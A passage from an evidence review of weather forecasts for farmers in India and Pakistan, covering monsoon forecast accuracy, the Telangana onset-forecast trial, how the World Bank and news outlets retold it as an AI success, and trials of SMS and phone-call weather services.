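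Their 2019 paper models a village with landowning farmers and landless workers. When the forecast is pessimistic, farmers plan to plant less and want fewer workers, which should push wages down. But some workers, expecting little work, leave for the city, which should push wages up. Either effect could be larger in the model, so the researchers turned to the survey data. A pessimistic forecast increased the share of workers who left in July and August by 2.4 percentage points, or 37 percent of the usual rate, and planting wages rose on balance. Harvest wages were also higher, since some of the workers who had left stayed away.

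The value of a forecast to a farmer can depend on whether other farmers have it too. Suppose a farmer normally hires 20 days of labour at 200 rupees a day (the numbers are invented). If only he knows that a dry season is likely, he hires 15 days and saves 1,000 rupees. If everyone knows, some workers leave and the wage rises to 220 rupees. He still hires 15 days, but saves only 700 rupees. The other 300 go to the workers who stayed. A study that gave the forecast to a few scattered farmers would overstate what farmers would gain from a national broadcast, and would miss what the workers gain.

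The size of these effects depends on the workers' other options. India guarantees rural households some public work at a minimum wage. Where that wage was one standard deviation higher, the effect of a pessimistic forecast on migration was 64 percent smaller.

Rosenzweig and Udry estimate that accurate forecasts across India would be worth 29.1 billion rupees to farmers and only 61 million to workers, or about 25 rupees for each migrant. The figure for farmers applies the gain from a correct forecast to all of India's 118.7 million farmers. That gain comes from villages where a correct forecast raised profits by 11.5 percent and a wrong one lowered them by as much. Across the country, the department's forecasts of above-normal or below-normal rain between 1999 and 2010 were right only slightly more than half the time. A forecast that is right 55 percent of the time would raise average profits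 by 0.55 × 11.5 − 0.45 × 11.5, or about 1.2 percent, a tenth of the gain from a correct forecast. Farmers would respond more to a better forecast, however, so the benefits of improving it could grow quickly. The model also takes crop prices as given, although a forecast that led a whole region to plant more could lower them.

Investors also respond to the forecast. Over ten announcements between 2013 and 2017, India's main share index rose by an average of 0.8 percent the day after an optimistic forecast and fell by 0.6 percent after a pessimistic one, although the index includes no farm or food-processing companies.

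### Suspicion of the forecasters

In 2012 Laxman Vishwanath Wadale, a farmer in Maharashtra's Jalna district, spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser after the weather department stood by its forecast of a normal monsoon. When a newspaper interviewed him, rainfall was 22 percent below normal and his fields were parched. Rosenzweig and Udry quote the article, which describes him as furious with the weather office for being wrong "once again".

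In 2017 farmers in Maharashtra filed a police complaint accusing the India Meteorological Department of serving seed companies. The companies do profit from a good forecast, because farmers then buy more seed and fertiliser, but they profit whether or not the forecast is honest. A single failed season cannot show whether the forecasters were biased or unlucky.

The department's record over many years is better evidence. If it had been exaggerating the rain to help sellers, its optimistic forecasts should have failed more often than its pessimistic ones. Between 1999 and 2010, both kinds were right about equally often. This test is weak because it covers only twelve national forecasts and ends seven years before the complaint. Still, it does not support the accusation, and a department that wanted to help sell seed would probably not have issued the forecast it did in 2026.

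### The 2026 monsoon

In April 2026 the department forecast seasonal rainfall of 92 percent of average. In late May it lowered the forecast to 90 percent, give or take 4 points, because it expected an El Niño. Actual rainfall was 87 percent of average, the fourth-lowest since 2001. The department called its forecast accurate and within the error limit, which is correct for the country as a whole.

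The regional forecasts did much worse, as the figures on Vikaspedia's page show.

| Area | Most likely rainfall, forecast in late May (% of average) | Actual rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 90 (86 to 94) | 87 |
| Northwest | below 92 | 94 |
| Central India | below 94 | 97 |
| South Peninsula | below 94 | 76 |
| Northeast | 94 to 106 | 74 |

Only the South Peninsula had rainfall in the category the department had forecast as most likely. The Northeast, where the department expected a normal season, had its driest since 1901. Central India and the northwest got more rain than forecast, which partly offset the Northeast's shortfall in the national total. One year cannot prove probability forecasts wrong, but a farmer in central India who planted less because of the regional forecast would have done so in a season when rainfall turned out normal.

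Differences within the regions were even larger. *Monsoon-2026* (Sharma, 2026), a summary for the private forecaster Skymet, reports a 30 percent rainfall surplus in Odisha, while *Monsoon 2026 report card* (Dayanidhi, 2026) reports that Meghalaya had 60 percent less rain than normal.

The Kerala forecast was also wrong. The department first predicted that the monsoon would arrive on 26 May, give or take four days, and later predicted a date between 28 May and 3 June. It arrived on 4 June, outside both ranges and nine days after the original date (the department counts eight). In this one year, the usual date of 1 June was a better prediction, off by three days.

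The error in the Kerala date mattered less to farmers inland than the low rainfall and slow advance that followed. June rainfall was 65 percent of average. On 28 June, more than three weeks after the Kerala onset, the monsoon had reached only the southern part of Madhya Pradesh, according to *Progress of rainfall as on 28 Jun 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ICAR-CRIDA, a government institute for dryland farming. The monsoon covered the whole country by 9 July, a day after the usual date. Its arrival in Kerala and its full coverage were both nearly on time, despite the low rainfall in June.

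July rainfall was 101 percent of average, but Hindustan Times' *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001* (2026) reported a 51.1 percent deficit in the week ending 15 July. Farmers who sowed as soon as the monsoon reached them in early July could have faced a dry spell right after sowing. Rain improved in late July, but August had another long break. Neither the national total nor the Kerala onset date showed these changes within the season.

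Farmers held back in June and then mostly caught up. By 25 June they had sown 18.3 million hectares, 23 percent less than a year earlier (Shagun, *Around 41% of sowing area under drought by June end*, 2026). The gap was 25 percent at the end of June but had narrowed to 2.9 percent by 31 July, according to agriculture ministry data (Shagun, *Kharif sowing recovers after July rain*, 2026). Some of the remaining shortfall was in rice. On 7 August the rice area was still 4.4 percent below the previous year's, while the oilseed area was 3 percent above it (The Pioneer, *Kharif sowing gap narrows down to 1.82 per cent*, 2026). At the end of August, when sowing was nearly over, the total area was 1.7 percent below the previous year's and almost 3 percent below normal (Business Standard, *Kharif sowing almost ends with acreage 1.7% lower than last year*, 2026).

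The drop was much smaller than Zimbabwe's in 1997, which suggests that the forecast of a poor monsoon did not cause a similar panic, although irrigation and the rain in late July may explain most of the difference. The department had also correctly forecast a dry June, which was a good reason to wait. The national figures do not show how many farmers waited because of the forecast and how many because their fields were dry. The area figures also exclude the cost of replacing seed that died and the yield that farmers lost by planting late.

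Farmers had some more local information. The department issued warnings for districts up to five days ahead and published daily updates on the monsoon's progress. ICAR-CRIDA's bulletins compared the rain so far with the normal amount in each of 36 meteorological subdivisions, and on 28 June they showed a shortage in 25 of them. A farmer could use the warnings to choose a day for spraying, and the bulletins to confirm that the season was late. Neither covered the few weeks ahead that matter for sowing. The AI-based messages that the agriculture ministry sent in 2025 forecast the local onset of the monsoon to help farmers decide when to sow. *Long-range forecasts as climate adaptation* (Burlig et al., 2024) tested forecasts of the same kind in a randomised trial in 250 villages.

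## A correct monsoon forecast in 250 Telangana villages

In May 2022, researchers visited farmers in Telangana, a state in south-central India, and offered some of them a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive there. The forecast turned out to be right. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest account of what the farmers did with it.

The trial covered two districts, Medak and Mahabubnagar, where rice is the main food crop and cotton the main cash crop. Fewer than 10 percent of the farmers got weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers. The researchers left out heavily irrigated villages, which depend less on the monsoon, and randomly assigned 250 others to three groups. They offered the forecast to 497 households in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to 248 households in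 50 villages. The comparison group, 495 households in the other 100 villages, got neither. Assigning whole villages made it less likely that the forecast would reach the comparison group through neighbours.

### The forecast and its record

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute, a climate research centre in Germany. It uses temperature and humidity in the preceding months to predict when the monsoon will start over a particular region, and the method works especially well for Telangana. It comes out about 40 days before the monsoon starts, early enough for a farmer to change crops or rent less land. The India Meteorological Department's Kerala forecast comes only about two weeks ahead.

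When the scientists tested the method on the years 1965 to 2015, it predicted the monsoon's onset to within a week in 73 percent of them. The researchers put the standard deviation of the onset date in Telangana at about 20 days, while their data for districts across monsoonal India suggest about 10. If onset dates follow a bell curve, predicting the average date every year would be accurate to within a week between 27 and 50 percent of the time. The method did much better than that in the back-test, but a back-test can overstate a method's accuracy if its developers chose the settings by looking at the same years.

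Farmers received the forecast, and interviewers explained that it had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. This conveys uncertainty more simply than the three rainfall categories of the southern African outlooks. The perfect record over the last ten years may have been partly luck, though, because a method that is right 73 percent of the time has only a 4 percent chance of being right in all ten.

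The interviewers told farmers that the 2022 monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, that a dry spell would follow from 20 to 29 June, and that continuous rain would come after that. They also named the *karte*, a period of about two weeks in the local farming calendar, for each part of the forecast.

To measure demand, the researchers asked each farmer the most they would pay for the forecast, then opened an envelope with a price in it. Farmers who had bid at least that much got the forecast at the envelope price, which was zero in 95 percent of cases. About 88 percent of the households received the forecast. The average bid was 89 rupees, a little over a dollar. This may understate what the forecast was worth to farmers, since they could hope to hear it from a neighbour for free.

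The rain followed the forecast closely. All 25 of the researchers' rain gauges recorded rain in the predicted window, the rain then slackened for about two weeks, and it picked up again after 29 June. Whether the monsoon was average, as the researchers describe it, depends on which rain counts as the onset. Their insurance contract defined the onset as 30 millimetres in five days with no long dry spell afterwards, and by that rule the monsoon was at least 15 days late at 13 of the 25 gauges. The researchers deliberately made the rule generous so that many farmers would be paid. But a farmer who sowed on the first showers without knowing about the dry spell could have lost the seed, so the forecast of the dry spell may have mattered as much as the forecast of the first rain.

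### Good news, bad news and no news

The onset date matters because an early monsoon gives a longer growing season. Using district yields from 1997 to 2022, the researchers estimate that a three-week delay cuts rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent, even when total rainfall is the same. A farmer who expects early rain should therefore plant more land and more cotton.

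Before giving anyone the forecast, the interviewers asked each farmer to place ten beans on the kartes, with more beans on the ones when they thought the monsoon was more likely to arrive. The average expected date was close to the actual one, but some farmers expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. Nearly half of this variation was between farmers in the same village. In the comparison group, 59 percent of the farmers who expected an early monsoon grew a cash crop, about 17 percentage points more than among those who expected a late one.

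The same June forecast was good news for some farmers and bad news for others, depending on when they had expected the rain. Farmers who had expected it in late May learned that the season would be shorter than they had hoped, so they should cut back. Those who had expected it in July got good news and should expand, while those who had expected it in mid-June learned little and should carry on as before. To test this, the researchers split the sample into three groups by prior belief. They had originally planned only two groups, but about 40 percent of the farmers already expected the monsoon in the forecast period. Using the expected date itself instead of the three groups gives similar results.

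Two or three weeks after the first visit, the interviewers repeated the bean exercise. Farmers in the comparison group were now off by an average of 0.70 kartes, or about ten days. In the forecast villages the gap was 26 percent smaller (*The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by the randomised-trial network J-PAL, gives 27 percent).

That is a modest shift for a forecast with such a good record. The standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates gives the forecast a weight of

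σp² / (σp² + σf²)

where σp is the spread of the farmer's prior belief and σf the spread of the forecast's errors. The farmers' beliefs had a typical spread of about 13 days. A forecast that falls within a week 73 percent of the time has a spread of about 6 days. By this rule, a farmer who took the record at face value would have moved about 80 percent of the way to the forecast. The comparison is rough, because the beans only recorded two-week periods and some households never took the forecast, but most farmers seem to have been cautious about a source that was new to them. Their stated trust in it rose substantially once the monsoon had come.

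The researchers also surveyed two or three households without the forecast in each forecast village. They found no sign that the forecast affected these households, although the estimate of its effect on when they expected the monsoon is very imprecise.

### What the farmers changed

The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers in the comparison villages who started out with similar beliefs. A star marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level before correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

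| Effect of the forecast | Bad news (expected early onset) | No news | Good news (expected late onset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22%* | −3% | +21% |
| Share growing a cash crop (percentage points) | +2 | +5 | +17* |
| Total spending on the farm | −9% | −4% | +31%* |
| Harvest (kilograms) | −25%* | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit (dollars) | −401 | −119 | −65 |
| Share with a business off the farm (percentage points) | +6 | +1 | −5 |
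| Business profit (dollars) | +80 | +17 | −44 |
| Welfare index (standard deviations) | +0.14* | 0.00 | +0.05 |

As one would expect, farmers who got bad news planted less land, those who got good news spent more and grew more cash crops, and those for whom the forecast was neither good nor bad news changed little. The farmers who got good news had expected late rain, and their response suggests that they took the June dates as the start of the monsoon despite the dry spell.

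Without the beans, the researchers would probably have missed all this and could easily have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast, because the averages over the whole forecast group barely moved. Farm spending changed by an average of 26 dollars on a base of 1,443, and the average change in land was also close to zero.

Off the farm, the pattern was reversed, with bad-news farmers more likely than good-news farmers to own a business such as a shop. That difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but it makes sense that a household expecting a poor season would put more effort into other work. Only 14 percent of the comparison households had a business, so the estimates are imprecise, and none of the three groups differs significantly from its comparison group in business ownership or profit. Households in the forecast villages were also 9 percentage points less likely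 to have taken a farm loan than those in the comparison group, where 47 percent had taken one. In Zimbabwe, a drought forecast had led banks to refuse credit, whereas the Telangana households may have wanted less of it.

### The floods

The good-news farmers planted better and spent about 440 dollars more than similar farmers without the forecast, but their profits were no higher. Heavy rain had flooded much of the area in early July, and the Potsdam forecast covers the timing of the monsoon but not floods. More than half of the households reported crop losses from flooding or storms, and farmers who had just paid for more land, fertiliser and labour had more to lose.

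The researchers repeated the analysis with the 554 households (46 percent) that reported no such losses. Among these, farmers with good news harvested 57 percent more than similar farmers without the forecast, a statistically significant difference. Their profits were 498 dollars higher, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 520 dollars lower to about 1,510 dollars higher. Farmers with bad news had profits 341 dollars lower than similar farmers without the forecast, with similar uncertainty.

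These estimates fit the researchers' explanation but are weak evidence for it. The researchers did not include this analysis in the plan they registered before the trial. Leaving out farmers who reported losses may also exclude too many farmers for whom the forecast turned out badly, since a farmer who planted an extra field of cotton has one more field that can flood. The forecast and comparison groups reported floods about equally often, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the bias depends on how much each household lost and how that loss depended on what it had planted.

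Bad-news farmers farmed less land, so lower farm profit is to be expected, but their profit fell by more than the cuts in spending and land would suggest. They earned an extra 80 dollars from business, which offset only a fifth of the fall, and they earned 114 dollars less from working for others. A later section discusses whether profit is the right measure of a forecast's benefit.

### Were the households better off?

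The evidence that forecast households were better off comes from a welfare index that combines food consumption, other consumption, assets, livestock, and savings minus debt. The index rose by 0.06 standard deviations across all forecast households, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Burlig and colleagues compare this with 0.02 for an emergency loan programme in Bangladesh and 0.11 for a large irrigation scheme in Rwanda, both of which cost far more than sending out a forecast.

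Most of the firm evidence in the index is about food. Households in the forecast villages spent 7 percent more on food per person, an increase of $0.87 over the past 30 days on a base of $13.22. This result is no longer significant after correcting for the five outcomes tested. The effects on assets and savings are positive but uncertain, and total spending per person did not change. The researchers added the index late, and they disclose this in their list of departures from the plan.

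The bad-news group had the largest rise in the index, 0.14, but also the largest fall in farm profit. One possible reason is that the survey took place late in the year, when many farmers had not yet sold their crops. The researchers counted unsold crops in profit, at local prices, but apparently not in savings. A farmer who had planted more would then show the debt but not yet the money from the harvest, and would look worse off on savings than one who had planted less. Some of the apparent gain in savings could have disappeared by spring. A real gain is also possible, because households that avoid debt can eat better during the season. Bad-news farmers reported slightly worse mental health, which the researchers attributed to the stress of hearing bad news.

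There is strong evidence that farmers believed the forecast and changed what they planted, but only suggestive evidence that they ended up better off. It would take another season or a larger sample to settle whether they did.

### One season

A forecast of an average monsoon onset was well suited to testing whether prior beliefs matter, because it was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. By contrast, in the researchers' model, a forecast of an early monsoon leads nearly everyone to plant more, except those who already expected it, and a forecast of a late one leads nearly everyone to plant less.

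The trial gave the forecast to about five households per village, in villages that averaged over 400 households, too few to change the local wage. A forecast for all of Telangana could change wages, as the national forecast did in Rosenzweig and Udry's study, or lead so many farmers to plant cotton that its price falls.

The bigger gap is that nobody in the trial received a wrong forecast. Judging by back-tests, the forecast date will be off by more than a week in about one year in four. In such a year, farmers told to expect an early monsoon would pay for extra land and cotton seed, and then the rains would come late. If a wrong forecast did as much harm as the correct one did good in 2022, the average benefit over many years would be 0.73 × 0.06 − 0.27 × 0.06, or about 0.03 standard deviations, half the measured effect. The harm may be smaller, because a forecast that misses by ten days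 still has some use and farmers adjusted only part of the way towards the 2022 forecast. Its size is unknown, and the trial has no data on it.

The farmers also heard the forecast in person from interviewers working with ICRISAT, a crop research institute that has worked in Telangana for over 50 years and that many farmers trust. A text message from an unfamiliar sender might have persuaded fewer farmers.

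### Compared with insurance

The insurance would pay farmers 3,700 rupees if the monsoon was 15 to 19 days late at their local gauge, 9,100 rupees for 20 to 29 days and 14,500 rupees (a little under 180 dollars) for 30 days or more. Most farmers got it free, by the same envelope method. Farmers bid 106 rupees for it on average, only slightly more than for the forecast.

Insurance compensates farmers for a late monsoon, but it did not change when they expected the monsoon to arrive, as beliefs were the same in the insurance and comparison villages. Insured farmers spent an average of 263 dollars, or 18 percent, more on their farms. The increase came from those who expected an early or average monsoon and were willing to invest more with some protection against being wrong. Farmers who expected a late monsoon did not spend more, presumably because they thought the season would be poor with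 or without a payout. Insurance therefore encourages farmers who are already optimistic, including those who are too optimistic, while only the forecast gave pessimistic farmers a reason to plant more.

Insured households were no better off on the welfare index (−0.02) and had more debt. This is a poor test of insurance, though, because insured farmers were 17 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to report damage from storms or heavy rain. The contract covered a late monsoon and paid nothing for floods, so neither the forecast nor the insurance protected farmers against the main disaster of that year.

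Forecasts and insurance could work together, since a forecast helps a farmer choose what to plant and insurance covers some of the loss when the forecast is wrong. The trial did not test the combination because no village got both.

### How the result was retold

In August 2026 the World Bank, which had helped to fund the trial, presented it as a success for AI. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) credits "AI-generated weather forecasts" with helping Telangana's farmers make better choices. According to another passage, quoted in Telangana Today (2026), an AI system led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and let others make net savings of up to 560 dollars.

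The increase of a third matches the 31 percent for good-news farmers. The 560-dollar figure does not appear in the latest version of the study, where savings minus debt rose by 184 dollars for all forecast households and by 372 dollars for the bad-news group. Neither increase is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the bad-news group runs from about −120 to 870 dollars, which includes both 560 and zero. The 560-dollar figure may come from an earlier version, such as the working paper *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024).

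The figure's meaning also changed as it was repeated. In the study, net savings means a household's savings minus its debts, and the effect is an average for a group. "As much as" makes it sound like a single farmer's best result, and the news stories reported it as money the forecasts had saved. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reported that AI-powered forecasts had helped small farmers save up to 560 dollars. According to IANS's *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (2026), AI was "already saving Indian farmers hundreds of dollars". None of these accounts mentions that farm profits did not rise.

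Deccan Chronicle (2026) is clearly about the same study, since it gives the same two districts and nearly 250 villages. It credits the forecasts to the state's agriculture department and reports that some farmers cut their costs by up to a third when the forecast was favourable. The trial found instead that farmers who received good news spent more.

The forecast was also not AI in the usual sense, and Burlig and colleagues never call it that. They describe a statistical method, published in 2016, that looks for "tipping points" in the climate before the monsoon. The method relies on past weather data, as AI weather models do, but so does a simple average of past onset dates. A definition of AI broad enough to include the method would also cover much of the forecasting that weather services did in the last century.

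The Innovation Commission (2025), which promotes AI forecasts for farmers, cites the trial as evidence that farmers respond to forecasts, along with the finding that they did so in five of six randomised trials. This is a fair use of the trial, because a farmer who gets a date for the monsoon has little reason to care which method produced it. But only a comparison with the observed rains can show whether an AI model's dates are as good as the ones in the trial. J-PAL reports that the trial helped persuade the government to send monsoon forecasts to many more farmers.

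## Phone weather services in Maharashtra and Pakistan

The Telangana farmers heard a single forecast in person. Phone messages cost much less, so a service can send them daily to help with smaller decisions after sowing, such as when to irrigate, spray or harvest. Researchers have tested two such services in large randomised trials, one in the Indian state of Maharashtra and the other in Punjab, Pakistan's main cotton-growing province. Farmers in both places used the information, but neither trial produced clear evidence that they earned more.

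### Text messages in Maharashtra

In 2007 Reuters launched a text-message service for Indian farmers called Reuters Market Light. Subscribers paid about $1.50 a month and received 75 to 100 messages with crop prices, weather forecasts, farming advice and commodity news. Fafchamps and Minten tested the service in 100 villages where Reuters had not advertised (*Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, 2012).

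J-PAL's *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers* describes the trial's design. The researchers chose five crops (tomatoes, pomegranates, onions, wheat and soybeans), one district for each crop, 20 villages in each district and ten farmers in each village. They then randomly divided the villages into three groups. They offered a free year of the service to all ten farmers in each village of the first group, three of the ten in the second, and none in the third. They included the second group to test whether farmers pass the information on.

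On average, the service had no statistically significant effect on the prices farmers received, on crop losses from rainstorms, or on which varieties they planted and how they grew them. Subscribers were 39 to 46 percent more likely to name it as a source of information on prices, weather or inputs, and slightly more likely to grade their crops and to sell at a more distant market. Younger subscribers got prices about 6 percent higher. They may have had more to learn, but the difference could also be chance, since comparing enough subgroups will usually turn up one that did better.

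Low use may explain the lack of an average effect. Only 59 percent of the farmers offered the service activated it. Some thought the company would charge them later, and others had changed their number or had a relative who moved away with the phone. If subscribers had gained 10 percent, the average gain among all farmers offered the service would have been about 6 percent. Low use would therefore have hidden a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

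The messages may also have contained little that farmers did not already know. By 2010, only 0.4 percent of the state's farmers had subscribed, which suggests that few thought the service worth $1.50 a month, although many may never have heard of it.

The best explanation for the price results is that farmers had little room to act. They sold almost everything at a nearby wholesale market, where a text message about prices gave them no bargaining power. Grading and the choice of market did change, and farmers controlled both. The same may be true of the weather messages. Farmers warned of rain can save onions that are drying in the field, but they can do little for soybeans that are weeks from harvest.

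The trial is weak evidence about weather forecasts. The weather messages came mixed with all the others, about three a day, so their effect cannot be isolated. Storm losses also hit only some farmers in any one year, which makes a reduction hard to detect in a sample of under a thousand. Still, according to J-PAL, the World Bank decided on the basis of the trial not to extend phone-based price information to all of India's extension agents.

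A trial of this kind can also miss benefits that reach whole markets. Parker, Ramdas and Savva (2016), in *Is IT Enough?*, studied the same service through a natural experiment, in which an outside event, not the researchers, determined who got the information. They found that the service reduced price differences between places by 12 percent. When prices move closer together, some farmers without the service also gain, and others lose. Comparing subscribers with non-subscribers in the same district would not show this.

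Camacho and Conover (2019), in *The impact of receiving SMS price and weather information*, studied 500 Colombian farmers and sent some of them about eight texts a week. The recipients valued the messages but did not get significantly better prices. An earlier version, *The Impact of Receiving Price and Climate Information in the Agricultural Sector* (2011), reported a significant reduction in crop losses, but the published abstract does not mention this reduction.

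### Calls to cotton growers in Pakistan

The Pakistani service added weather forecasts to farming advice and gave no market prices, so a trial could isolate the effect of the forecasts. Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, already made automated calls to cotton growers in Punjab. In PxD's *Cottoning on* (2022), 45 percent of the cotton farmers interviewed said they had access to weather information. Existing services required a paid call, an internet connection or a subscription to a particular phone company. PxD expected its free forecasts to save farmers money because less fertiliser would wash away in unexpected rain.

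From 2022 the calls gave the expected rain in millimetres and the highest and lowest temperatures, two days ahead, for the farmer's tehsil, an administrative area about the size of an American county. The calls came from a number that farmers associated with the provincial agriculture department. They did not include probabilities. PxD and its forecast provider agreed on thresholds for reporting rain, so every farmer got the same cut-off, although some would want to act on a smaller chance of rain than others.

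Jess Rudder and Davide Viviano ran the trial with PxD among roughly 400,000 growers in 35 tehsils. *Learning from Weather Forecasts and Short-Run Adaptation* (Rudder and Viviano, 2024) reports that the rain forecasts were right on 79 percent of days on average, and on 61 percent in the worst tehsil. Satellites recorded at least some rain on about 60 percent of the season's days. If both figures count rain in the same way, predicting rain every day would have been right about 60 percent of the time, and the forecasts were wrong about half as often.

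### Why the share of farmers matters

In a pilot survey, nearly 80 percent of farmers had discussed the weather with other farmers in the past week. This makes an ordinary trial misleading. If PxD calls half the farmers in an area and they tell the other half, both halves act on the forecast, and comparing them shows no effect even though the forecast has changed what everyone does. To measure the whole effect, researchers need a second area where few people get the calls.

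The Telangana researchers dealt with this by giving the forecast to only some villages. Rudder and Viviano could not do the same, because the government's list of phone numbers recorded each farmer's tehsil but not their village. Instead, they varied the share of farmers called in each tehsil. In 10 randomly chosen tehsils, the share was 5 to 15 percent. In the other 25, it was 35 to 65 percent at first and rose to 55 to 85 percent late in the season. Within each tehsil, a computer chose at random which numbers to call. Farmers in the control group still got the usual farming advice, but no forecasts.

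This gives four groups of farmers: called or not called, in a tehsil with low or high coverage. Uncalled farmers in low-coverage tehsils are the best available stand-in for people without the service, though an imperfect one because a few of their neighbours did get the calls. The difference between uncalled farmers in low-coverage and high-coverage tehsils measures the spillover.

A survey firm phoned a different group of farmers each week and asked on which days they had irrigated, fertilised or sprayed. It completed about 5,700 interviews. Only 37 percent of those called took part, and they had listened to 58 percent of the previous season's advice calls, compared with 43 percent for the whole list. Effects among all 400,000 growers are therefore probably smaller than the survey suggests.

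Even these farmers used the service irregularly. Three quarters listened to at least one weather call, and those who did heard about 30 percent of the calls on average. Listening was slightly more common where the rain forecasts were more accurate, and the next section covers how errors reduce a service's audience. About half of the control group had received weather news from an official source in the past week, usually through the internet, television or radio, compared with about 60 percent of farmers who got the calls. So for many farmers the calls replaced or added to other, less local forecasts, and the trial measures only the calls' benefit beyond those forecasts.

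### Working around the rain

Rudder and Viviano compared the dates of farm work with satellite records of rain. The table shows how often farmers did three jobs on a dry day. A star marks differences significant at the 5 percent level.

| Job | Not called, low coverage | Called, low coverage | Not called, high coverage | Called, high coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigating | 22.3% | +3.2 points | +10.4 points* | +15.1 points* |
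| Fertilising | 17.4% | +0.5 | +5.3* | +7.0* |
| Spraying pesticide | 21.7% | +2.2 | +5.1 | +8.7* |

Farmers who got the calls in high-coverage tehsils were 37 to 67 percent more likely to avoid rain, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 40 to 68 percent, which matches the table.

The design was necessary because most of the effect on irrigation also reached farmers who received no calls. A trial that compared called and uncalled farmers only within the high-coverage tehsils would have found a difference of 4.7 percentage points, less than a third of the full effect of 15.1 points.

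How it reached the uncalled farmers is less clear. Those in high-coverage tehsils were 4.8 points more likely to say that another farmer had told them about the weather than those in low-coverage tehsils. Even if all of these extra farmers had moved their irrigation from a wet day to a dry one, that would explain less than half of the 10.4 points. Farmers may also copy what they see in neighbouring fields, which the survey did not measure.

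The tehsils may also have differed by chance. Only 10 had low coverage, so rain at awkward times in just a few of them would be enough to lower the figure for dry days. Rudder and Viviano found that the two groups had similar total rainfall and similar numbers of rainy days (111 and 109). This makes chance less likely, but the rain could still have fallen at different times relative to the work.

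Some other results are weaker than one would expect if the forecasts had changed farmers' behaviour this much. When interviewers asked "Do you think it will rain tomorrow?", the answers of uncalled farmers in low-coverage tehsils matched PxD's forecast 43 percent of the time. The answers of called farmers in high-coverage tehsils matched it about 5 percentage points more often, which is still only about as often as coin tosses would. The forecasts had no clear effect on the timing of herbicides or fungicides. Called farmers in high-coverage tehsils were less likely to avoid rain when planting, although that was early in the season and the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. An index of all six jobs rose only slightly, and not significantly, when the researchers used recorded rain. It rose significantly for called farmers in high-coverage tehsils when the researchers used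 PxD's forecast rain instead.

The measure of a dry day is also strict. Satellites recorded heavy rain on only about 28 days of the season, so many of the "rainy" days may have had just a light shower, which is no reason to put off irrigating. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that the calls changed the timing of farm work and that some of the change spread to neighbours, but the size of the change is uncertain.

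Farmers also avoided irrigating in the heat a little more often. There was less room to improve, since 84 percent of the comparison group already irrigated on days below 37°C.

### Harvest, spending and profit

In July 2023, long after the harvest, the researchers phoned about 2,000 of the farmers again to ask about their yields, costs and income. About 1,400 gave usable answers. The table compares farmers in high-coverage tehsils who received the service's calls with farmers in low-coverage tehsils who did not. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

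| Per acre | Comparison farmers | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (maunds, about 40 kg each) | 11.5 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 |
| Revenue (rupees) | 95,800 | +2,300 | −14,900 to +19,600 |
| Spending on inputs (rupees) | 65,000 | +7,600 | +300 to +14,900 |
| Profit (rupees) | 29,600 | −4,500 | −19,000 to +10,000 |

Yields may have risen by 7 percent or not at all. Profit could have fallen by nearly two thirds or risen by a third. Only the 12 percent increase in spending on inputs is statistically significant, and PxD had expected farmers to save on inputs.

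Rudder and Viviano suggest that farmers who moved their work to fit the forecast may have had to pay more for it in the short run. For example, many growers in the area use both public canals and private wells, so a farmer who wants water on a particular day can pump it but must pay for the pumping. Rudder and Viviano also report that cotton prices were 2 to 4 percent lower in high-coverage tehsils, perhaps because of crowding at harvest, when 90 percent of farmers hire workers. These price differences are well within the range of chance.

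Adapting to a forecast plausibly costs money. *Costs of Climate Adaptation* (Du Puy and Shrader, 2026) measures those costs on French farms by comparing what farms do when the weather is the same but the forecast differs. The Pakistani evidence for such costs is weak, though. Uncalled farmers in the high-coverage tehsils also spent 5,700 rupees more than those in low-coverage ones, and the difference between called and uncalled farmers in the same tehsils was small and not significant. The forecasts may have raised both groups' spending through the spillovers described above, or farmers in the 10 low-coverage tehsils may have spent less that year for other reasons.

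The other reading is that the calls raised or lowered profit, but the trial was far too imprecise to detect the change. The likely benefit is small enough to support this. High coverage and the calls together moved about 7 in 100 fertiliser applications from rainy days to dry ones. If rain washes away a quarter of the fertiliser applied on a rainy day (an invented share), this would save farmers less than 2 percent of their fertiliser. Even if they had spent their whole 65,000 rupees on fertiliser, the saving would be about 1,100 rupees an acre, while the standard error of the profit estimate is 7,400. A later section covers how many farmers a trial needs to measure effects of this size.

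A benefit that small could still justify the calls, which cost 29 US cents per farmer a year according to *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020), a companion paper about the trial's method. On an average farm of five and a half acres, a gain of 20 rupees an acre would more than cover this. But the results are uncertain enough that the calls could also have caused a loss many times larger than their cost, so the low cost does not settle whether farmers should have the service.

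The season also made measurement harder. Farmers reported yields for 2022 that were less than half of the roughly 26 maunds an acre that the surveyed farmers had reported for the year before. Pakistan had catastrophic floods that summer, and a two-day rain forecast offers little protection against a flood. The farmers were also recalling costs and harvests from many months earlier. Profit was not among the trial's registered primary outcomes, which include yields, input use and information sharing (Rudder and Viviano 2022, *Bundling Weather Forecasts and Agronomic Advisory for Farmers in Pakistan*).

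The second reading is safer. The trial shows that farmers changed the timing of their work, but not whether this made them richer or poorer.

### How many farmers to call

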